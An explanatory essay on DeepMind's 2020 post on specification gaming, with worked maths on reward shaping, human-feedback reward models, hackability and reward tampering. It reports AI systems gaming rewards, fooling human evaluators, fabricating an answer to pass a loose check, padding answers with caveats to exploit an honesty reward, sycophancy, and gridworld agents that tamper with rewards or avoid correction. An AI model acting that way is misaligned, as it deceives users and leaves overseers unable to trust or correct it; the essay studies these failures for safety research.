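# DeepMind's 2020 post "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" and its account of causes

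## What does the 2020 post say, and for whom was it written?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a short illustrated post that nine researchers at the AI company DeepMind published on its blog on 21 April 2020. Most of their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a designer sets a score and software learns by trial and error to raise it. In the cases they collected, the score went up but the designer did not get the intended result. The post explains why some researchers welcome such behaviour, discusses its causes, and names three problems that any solution would have to address.

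### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part that learns and chooses, and everything outside it is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes their interaction formally. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of choosing each possible action in each state. As Sutton and Barto explain in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, the agent isn't told which actions are right and has to discover by trying which ones bring the most reward. Training adjusts the policy accordingly.

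An action can bring a small reward now and cost a large one later, so training aims at the whole stream of future rewards. The usual measure is the discounted return from time *t*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an agent that maximises the return would choose those rewards over a one-off reward of 8. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the target is the expected return, and a policy that maximises it is optimal.

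The designer's wishes enter the formula only through the rewards. Sutton and Barto tell students in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them "even at the cost of losing the game". They also treat the computation of the reward as outside the agent, which cannot change it at will. Krakovna and colleagues question this convention towards the end of their post.

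### The definition and the argument from ingenuity

The post introduces its definition with two comparisons. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and finds that his food and drink turn to metal too. A student who will get a good mark for correct homework copies someone else's answers and learns nothing. Midas suffered because his wish was badly specified, whereas the student probably knows what the teacher wants and takes the shortcut anyway. The definition covers both cases because it compares behaviour with the intended outcome, regardless of whether the person or system understood the intention.

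Krakovna and colleagues also use "task specification" broadly, to cover the reward function, the choice of training environment, and any auxiliary rewards the designer adds to help the agent learn. A designer can therefore write a correct reward function and still misspecify the task, for instance by training the agent in a simulator whose physics is wrong.

The post's main argument starts with a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The designers based a reward on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the brick over, which was much easier than stacking it. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the goal is to test a learning algorithm or to get the bricks stacked. Researchers who develop these algorithms use tasks such as Atari video games to test whether an algorithm can reach whatever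 objective they give it. An agent that finds an unforeseen route has passed that test, so the post calls specification gaming "a good sign" in this context. For someone who needs the bricks stacked, the same inventive behavior is a failure.

The authors conclude that the specification is at fault and that the algorithm worked as it should. Building agents that do what people intend therefore takes reward design as well as algorithm design. The authors expect reward design to matter more as algorithms get better at finding loopholes.

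The first half of this argument is a little hasty. The post itself says that researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, and a loophole that makes a difficult task easy spoils the test. The high score then shows that the algorithm searches well, but not whether it could have learned to play the game. So even researchers with no interest in Lego have some reason to object to loopholes.

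The post puts Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, at the opposite end of a spectrum from the flipped brick. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page places the move in the second game of their match (the post has "second match"), puts the chance of anyone using it at 1 in 10,000, and says it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo had learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing against versions of itself, and the move went against what Go players had believed for centuries. The post treats both solutions as the same kind of ingenuity. In Go, the literal objective and the designers' goal are both to win under the rules, so a strange move that wins is welcome. In the brick task, the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, but the designers wanted a finished stack, so it could earn the reward by flipping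 the brick instead of stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues draw this as a spectrum of unexpected solutions, running from undesirable to desirable as the specification becomes more correct, and they admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. An example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) would fall somewhere in the middle. An evolutionary search program, given the task of designing a circuit that keeps time, produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. This could satisfy someone who only needed a steady beat on that bench, but not someone who wanted a clock that worked elsewhere.

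The lack of an objective test for telling good solutions from bad ones follows fairly directly from the definition. Such a test would have to compare solutions with what the designer intended, and if the designer could write that down completely, it could serve as the specification. In practice, people look at the behaviour and judge whether it is what they had in mind.

### Five causes and three challenges

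The rest of the post is mostly about how specifications go wrong. A designer may add shaping rewards, which are given for steps towards a goal, and so change which policy is optimal. In the video game CoastRunners, for example, a boat went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A designer may also describe the desired result incompletely, as with the Lego brick. The designer can avoid describing the result by having the system learn a reward function from human judgements, but the learned function, or reward model, can be inaccurate. A simulated robot hand fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp it. Simulators also have bugs, and a simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead. The post attributes this to the designer's false assumptions about the simulated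 physics, and suggests that a system for managing real traffic could similarly exploit software flaws its designers hadn't thought of. The last cause is reward tampering, in which an agent operating in the real world might alter the computer that holds its reward function, or nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Krakovna and colleagues draw "at least three challenges" from these causes. The first is to capture the human concept of a task faithfully in a reward function, which covers the problems with shaping, incomplete descriptions and inaccurate reward models. The second is to avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain, or to design agents that correct them instead of gaming them. The third is to avoid reward tampering. They offer no solution of their own, but mention approaches that other researchers have proposed, from reward modelling to the design of agents'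 incentives. They judge the problem "far from solved".

### Where the material came from

Much of this material was already in circulation. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, the post's first author, had published a list of specification gaming examples that combined collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. The list began with 30 entries and had grown to around 60 by the time of the post, as readers sent in more. Its length strengthens the case, because people shown a single example tend to reply that the designer should have closed that loophole, and that reply is harder to defend after several dozen examples. The list is good evidence that specification gaming takes many forms, but it is weaker evidence for the post's statement that such behaviours "are common", because nobody counted the training runs in which the agent did as its designers hoped.

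The causes have a forerunner as well. Amodei and colleagues, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had written in 2016 about "reward hacking", by which they meant solutions that are "valid in some literal sense but don't meet the designer's intent". That is very close to the definition of 2020. They listed six sources of it, several of them illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

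- **Partially observed goals.** The robot can only judge the office through its sensors, so if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes.
- **Complicated systems.** The more complex the agent and its available strategies, the likelier it is that some exploitable bug affects the reward.
- **Abstract rewards.** Some goals involve concepts that a neural network has to learn, and inputs of the right kind can fool neural networks.
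- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances stops doing so under strong optimisation. If reward depends on how much bleach the robot uses, it may pour bleach down the drain.
- **Feedback loops.** An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer reveal which adverts are useful.
- **Environmental embedding.** Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it.

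Simulator bugs, inaccurate reward models and reward tampering all have close counterparts in Amodei and colleagues' earlier list of causes. The post treats shaping rewards as a separate cause and leaves out feedback loops. Krakovna and colleagues also build on Amodei and colleagues' argument that wrong objectives have general causes and shouldn't be blamed on the incompetence of individual designers. They added many real cases, a broader idea of what a specification includes, and a way of presenting the subject to people who are proud of their algorithms.

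### Readers' objections and later use

Commenting on the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the alignment researcher John Wentworth was unsure whom it was for. Wentworth thought most of it would already be obvious to readers of that site, though it would be "awesome" for a class of undergraduates who had never considered the problem. The only possibly new element was the division into three challenges, which Wentworth doubted was a natural one. Krakovna replied that the post was an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers, particularly those in reinforcement learning, and connected their perspective with that of safety research. Krakovna added that it was not meant to introduce new concepts or a principled breakdown of the problem.

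Koen Holtman, another safety researcher, thought the post did not serve that purpose well. Holtman liked the picture of the spectrum and could see work for safety researchers in the post, on reward design and on avoiding tampering, but there seemed to be none for designers of learning algorithms. One of the post's diagrams splits the building of aligned agents into algorithm design and reward design, and notes under algorithm design that specification gaming is valid. A specialist in algorithms could reasonably conclude from this that they had nothing to contribute.

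Krakovna conceded that the call to action could be clearer and supplied one. For now, she said, algorithm researchers should know that designing aligned agents is broader than their own work, that it involves difficult unsolved problems, and that sufficiently advanced agents will need general solutions to these rather than ad hoc ones. If they are ever in a position to deploy an advanced system, they should look for such solutions with the help of the safety literature or people in the field. This advice encourages awareness and caution but gives algorithm designers no research to do, so Holtman's objection largely stands. The post itself contains a better answer, which the diagram omits. Its discussion of false assumptions raises the question of whether one could design "agent architectures" that correct such assumptions instead of gaming them, which is a question for exactly the people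 Holtman had in mind.

The post is still cited as a reference for the term "specification gaming". It appears in the bibliographies of *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) and *Building to the Test* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write code. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) repeats the post's definition word for word and credits Krakovna and colleagues with "the most comprehensive treatment" of the subject, a much stronger claim than Krakovna made.

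The meaning of "specification gaming" has shifted a little since the post. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites the post for the term and gives "reward hacking" as another name for it, though it notes that some people keep "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. The paper studies language models after training, and counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In one test, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but one of the files it needs is empty. The prompt explains that a program will check only loosely that every task has an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article, which satisfies the check but not the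 literal instruction to summarise an article. In the 2020 post's reinforcement-learning examples, the reward was both the instruction and the check, so there was no need to separate them.

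## How do badly designed rewards lead to gaming, and does human feedback help?

A robot arm that moves at random will almost never stack two bricks. If its designer rewards only finished stacks, the agent almost never receives a reward to learn from. Shaping rewards, which are given for intermediate steps, get the learning started, but the agent can also collect them without finishing a stack. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such rewards can change the optimal policy "if they are not potential-based", but they don't explain this condition, which comes from a 1999 theorem.

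### Which extra rewards are safe

The problem was familiar by then. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

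Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount rate. Adding this reward never changes which policies are optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Any other change may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment that rules this out.

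The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out their discounted sum for an episode that starts in state $s_0$ and stops after *N* steps in state $s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent can't influence where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ can't favour one policy over another. But it does influence where it ends up, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops.

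If a designer ignores this requirement, the agent can learn to prefer a worse outcome. Grześ gives the example of an agent that can end an episode in one of two states. The first brings a real reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second brings a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. For any discount rate above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent scores higher by choosing the first, which brings no real reward. The same thing can happen if a designer cuts off every episode after a fixed number of steps, because whatever state the agent is in then becomes the last one. In an episode that never stops, $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero, so the end term vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded.

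An invented boat race shows how much depends on the form of the extra reward. The finish pays 10, the boat can reach it in five steps, and the discount rate is 0.95. Racing to the finish is then worth 0.95⁴ × 10 = 8.15, and going in circles is worth nothing. To help the agent learn, the designer adds a target on the route that pays 1 when the boat hits it on its second step. Unfortunately the target reappears. A boat that races to the finish hits it once and earns 0.95 + 8.15 = 9.10. A boat that keeps turning back can hit it on every second step, and earns

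$$0.95 + 0.95^3 + 0.95^5 + \cdots = \frac{0.95}{1-0.95^2} = 9.74$$

so circling has become the better policy.

Suppose the designer instead sets the potential to 1 at the target and on the stretch beyond it, and to 0 before the target and at the finish. Reaching the target now brings an extra 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. Turning back costs 1 on the next step, and after discounting this loss exactly cancels the gain. The boat that carries on to the finish also gives the gain back, through deductions of 0.05 on each of the next two steps and 1 on the last. Both totals return to what they were before the designer added anything:

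| Reward | Racing to the finish | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Finish only | 8.15 | 0 |
| Finish, plus 1 per target hit | 9.10 | 9.74 |
| Finish, plus the potential-based reward | 8.15 | 0 |

If the starting state had a different potential, both totals would shift by the same constant, and finishing would still earn 8.15 more. The extra reward still helps because the agent first gets positive feedback on step two instead of step five.

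The flat bonus of 1 isn't always harmful, so the flaw is easy to miss. At a discount rate of 0.9, finishing earns 7.46 and circling earns 4.74. The agent starts to circle only when its designer gives distant rewards more weight, a change unrelated to the target.

The theorem protects the optimal policy for the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake. The theorem also doesn't supply a useful potential. Klassen suggests estimating how much reward an agent could still earn from each state, which is easy on a small grid but harder for a robot with many joints. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee, which suggests that designers often find such rewards good enough.

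### CoastRunners and the Lego brick

The CoastRunners boat behaved much like the circling boat above, and Krakovna and colleagues describe its reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward. But according to the original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers did not add a reward for the targets. They trained the agent on the game's own score, which rewards hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. They had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and had included the game in a set of racing games for testing learning algorithms.

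The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

CoastRunners is therefore better described as an example of a poor proxy, because the researchers used the game's score, which was easy to get, as a stand-in for winning the race. The post's label, reward shaping, is defensible, since the game's makers presumably put the targets along the route to draw players forwards. But the two diagnoses call for different fixes. A designer who has added a harmful bonus to a sound reward for finishing can solve the problem by replacing the bonus with a potential-based one, but if the score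 itself is the wrong measure, shaping won't help and the designer has to replace the score. OpenAI's researchers had the second problem, and the remedies they proposed, such as learning from human demonstrations or feedback, were ways of getting a different reward.

The Lego brick example involves reward shaping, although the post uses it to illustrate an incomplete description of the final outcome. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave the agent a reward of 1.00 whenever the bricks were stacked. With that reward alone, the agent learned nothing when it had to start with both bricks on the table. So they added 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the red brick and 0.25 for grasping it, along with rewards that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and the brick neared its destination. With all of these rewards,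 the agent learned to stack the bricks.

The program recognised a grasp by checking whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues wrote "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to pass the check by flipping the brick over.

The post's wording suggests that the reward rose with the height of the brick's bottom face. A LessWrong reader asked why the arm hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the face above 3 cm, so the agent had no reason to do anything harder than flip the brick, and promised to correct the description.

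The details also show that an agent can game a flawed reward even when the intended behavior would earn the most. Each attempt lasted 150 time steps, so an agent that collected only the grasping reward could earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, whereas agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If the faulty version used the same amounts, stacking was still by far the best policy, and the agent had settled for an easy reward before discovering the larger one. Popov and colleagues saw something similar when an agent held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns optimal policies, so a designer can't use it to predict how an agent will behave while it is still learning.

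The flipped brick fits three of the post's causes. A shaping reward encouraged the flip, the designers had described a grasp badly, and they had made a false assumption about what it meant for a brick to be 3 cm above the table. The causes overlap, so counting the examples under each would mean little.

Popov and colleagues also trained the agent without shaping. They began each attempt at a random point along a successful run, sometimes with the brick already in the hand, so the agent often started close to the goal. It learned to stack from the 1.00 reward alone within a million time steps, or less than an hour of simulated time on 16 robots. This method removes the loopholes that come with intermediate rewards, but it requires a human demonstrator or an already trained controller to produce the successful runs.

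### Learning the reward from people's choices

Many goals are easier to recognise than to describe. In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including two of the later authors of the 2020 post, published a way to learn a reward from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to explain the answers. The network assigns a reward $\hat r$ to each moment of a clip, and the sums determine the probability that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

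$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

If the first clip's rewards add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Meanwhile, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and people judge new clips of its behaviour as it improves.

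The method worked well on tasks that are hard to specify. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant result. On a set of standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, evaluators tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing others. This in effect gave the agent a well-shaped reward, though the evaluators weren't trying to provide one, and the agent beat one trained on the game's score with a standard algorithm. Results in other Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past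 the first level.

But the people who judge the clips can be wrong, as they were about the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. Krakovna and colleagues credit the case to Christiano and colleagues' paper, but it comes from OpenAI's post about the work, not the paper's main text. According to the post, the researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

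The reward model may have predicted people's choices quite accurately, because people did choose the clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the error. The white lines gave the evaluators the visual information they needed.

A different failure appeared in Pong when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program had replaced the human evaluators in these tests and compared clips by the game's real score, so evaluators' mistakes cannot explain the failure. The comparisons were correct but covered only the agent's clumsy early play. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in those clips, where the reward model was a poor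 guide because it had captured only part of the real reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixes this, so the post's advice to correct a reward model with additional feedback fits Pong much better than the grasping hand.

Language models have the grasping hand's problem on a larger scale, because companies train many of them on people's preferences between answers. When people prefer answers that agree with them, training can make a model flatter its users at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of cheating by AI agents, describes sycophancy as an early form of reward gaming in language models. It also cites evidence that optimising too hard against a learned reward model can worsen results, as judged by a stronger reward model. Human feedback therefore helps most when people can recognise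 success and keep checking for it as the agent changes.

### How close does a reward have to be?

If hand-written and learned rewards are both imperfect, it matters whether an imperfect reward can ever be safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this question. It calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and unhackable otherwise.

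Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it gives one set of clean rooms a higher reward than another, the owner values that set at least as much.

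This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, the policy's proxy and true values are both 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the random policy higher even though its true value is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally in finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current step. Their result covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where one can adjust every action probability slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either at least one is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, ranking all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only constant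 rewards and omits equivalent pairs, which include any reward and its potential-based reshaping.

The result covers the set of all policies that choose actions by fixed probabilities in each state. It also holds for only the policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, because these contain an open set too. It still holds if the agent must be almost, but not completely, predictable. Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never choose at random, are an exception. If at least two policies in a finite set lead to different behaviour, then for every reward function there is another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, and the pair is unhackable on that set. Such pairs also exist for some infinite sets that have no open subset.

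This matters for the post's first challenge, capturing a human concept faithfully in a reward function, because a near miss always leaves some pair of policies in the wrong order. But the definition of hackability counts every such pair, including ones that no training run would ever come across, and Skalse and colleagues admit that it is "arguably too strict". In one of their examples, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy would earn little of it but solve climate change. They also say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes further than the theorem, which rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone but leaves open how often a decent proxy does harm in practice.

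Their practical advice is to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and to test a policy before deploying it. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task instructions mentioned no reviewer. It also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty, by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. Anthropic resumed training from a version that had not yet learned these habits and changed the training environments to stop the model from learning them again.

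The disclaimers resemble the hand in front of the camera, since honest answers often include caveats but adding more doesn't make an answer more honest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the honesty reward came from a learned model or a fixed rule, so the case is evidence about gaming a proxy for a human value, but not necessarily a reward model. It also shows that a developer can catch such behaviour during training and undo it.

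Catching every flaw is harder. By the spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. In some cases, its automated monitors had correctly detected a problem, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false positive and left the environment in training.

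## How do false assumptions and tampering lead to gaming, and what can prevent it?

The robot that hooked its legs together comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. The simulator let one leg pass into the other, and the overlap produced phantom forces that pushed the body along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such examples to "a failure of abstraction", in which the designer works from a simplified picture of the environment and the agent exploits a detail that the picture leaves out. They argue that this problem also applies outside simulators, though they expect some readers to find the examples funny but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs. In the post's traffic example, the designer assumes, probably without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. As tasks become more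 complex, designers overlook more of these details.

The designer makes a similar mistake in both cases, but the consequences are less alike. The sliding trick would fail as soon as someone built the robot, so the mistake wastes a training run, whereas a trick that exploited a security hole in the traffic network would work on real roads.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to correct its designer's false assumptions. The agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets that reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

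In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If it optimizes the reward function as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them. If $w^*$ stands for the true reward, $\tilde w$ for the stated one and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, then

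$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M\right]\right)$$

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. Alice's choice therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and the robot remains uncertain.

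To handle this uncertainty, the robot samples rewards that Alice might have meant and picks the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour around the lava takes eight. Taken literally, a reward that ignores lava gives −4 for the direct route and −8 for the detour. But if one of the sampled rewards gives −10 for lava, the direct route could total −14, so the robot takes the detour.

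In simulated tests, robots that planned this way avoided lava more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot found the task much harder when they first sorted every square into the terrain types Alice knew, because they could then mistake lava for a target. In another test, two sensors gave consistent readings during training but conflicting readings for lava later. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

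The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that something close to it is among the candidates the robot considers. Most importantly, it assumes that the stated reward works well in training. That assumption fails for the walking robot, whose reward already produced sliding in the simulator, so the method would treat sliding as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method suits the traffic system better if the designer tested it on ordinary days and the security hole appears later as something unfamiliar.

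### How an agent can reach its own specification

Designers also commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect its specification. Krakovna and colleagues say this is true in a sandboxed simulator, which is sealed off from everything else, but false in the real world. The assumption may not always hold in a simulator either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score from inside the game.

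A sandbox may also be less closed than its designers believe. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had left supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet. This is an example of a false assumption by the designers, but not necessarily of specification gaming.

Every real-world specification has a physical form, because something has to store the objective and compute the reward. The traffic system's reward function would be a program on a computer, and the preferences it should serve would be in its users' heads. A very advanced system could take over the computer and set its reward to a high value.

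The users are an easier target. Suppose the system earns reward when drivers are satisfied with their journeys. It can give them better directions to the crowded city centre, or nudge them to prefer a shopping centre on the ring road that is easier to reach. If drivers end up equally satisfied, both strategies earn the same reward, because it depends only on their satisfaction. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes, but do not present it as established.

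### Judging the future by the present reward function

One could try to protect the reward function by isolating or encrypting it, but Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most defences. They prefer to remove the agent's reason to tamper. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, so it can gain by changing the function that will produce them. Their agent scores the future with the reward function it has now. At time *k*, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

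$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time *t*, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that time, and *m* is the last step. Changing future settings raises the first sum directly, but it can affect the second only by changing what the agent does later.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid, where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and leave rocks out. The initial reward settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the settings, but the agent can also change them itself by stepping on two other squares. An ordinary agent earns the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. One diamond and one rock there then earn 2 per step, but would cancel out under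 the intended settings.

An agent that uses its current reward function has no such reason to inflate the settings, but it may still resist correction. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The designer can prevent this by having the agent plan as if it would always follow its current function. It then has no reason to avoid the user, whose square lies on the direct route, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This suits a designer who expects to make corrections, while an agent that takes changes to its reward function into account suits one who is worried about accidental changes.

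The second design's guarantee requires that the reward function influence the world only through the agent's actions and depend only on the state of the world. If outsiders could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The guarantee also protects bad reward functions. In the traffic system, a current function that rewards driver satisfaction would give a full score to a plan that changes what drivers will want later. To prevent this, the designer would have to define the reward by the journeys drivers want now.

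An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. They suggest calculating the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, which it also uses for planning, instead of directly from its sensors. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. They base their results on causal diagrams and leave practical algorithms and experiments for later work.

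### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, November 2020), which five of the post's authors wrote with Richard Ngo, proposes a different remedy. A supervisor scores each action by how good its overall consequences are likely to be, so the agent can be short-sighted and choose the action with the highest expected approval. But if an action tampers with the channel that carries the score, the agent still receives a false score for that action.

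One proposed solution is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to evaluate the other. It learns only from that evaluation, so an action that corrupts the feedback channel usually inflates the score of a different action.

To see why decoupled approval helps, suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. It starts by doing each half the time. With ordinary approval, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen separately from the one it takes, so the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. Working then scores 1 + 5 = 6 on average and tampering scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to work.

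Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, the expected policy update is the same as it would be without corruption. They think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, then in the example tampering would score 5 on average and working would score 1. The supervisor also has to judge actions that the agent never carries out, which may be harder than judging what it did.

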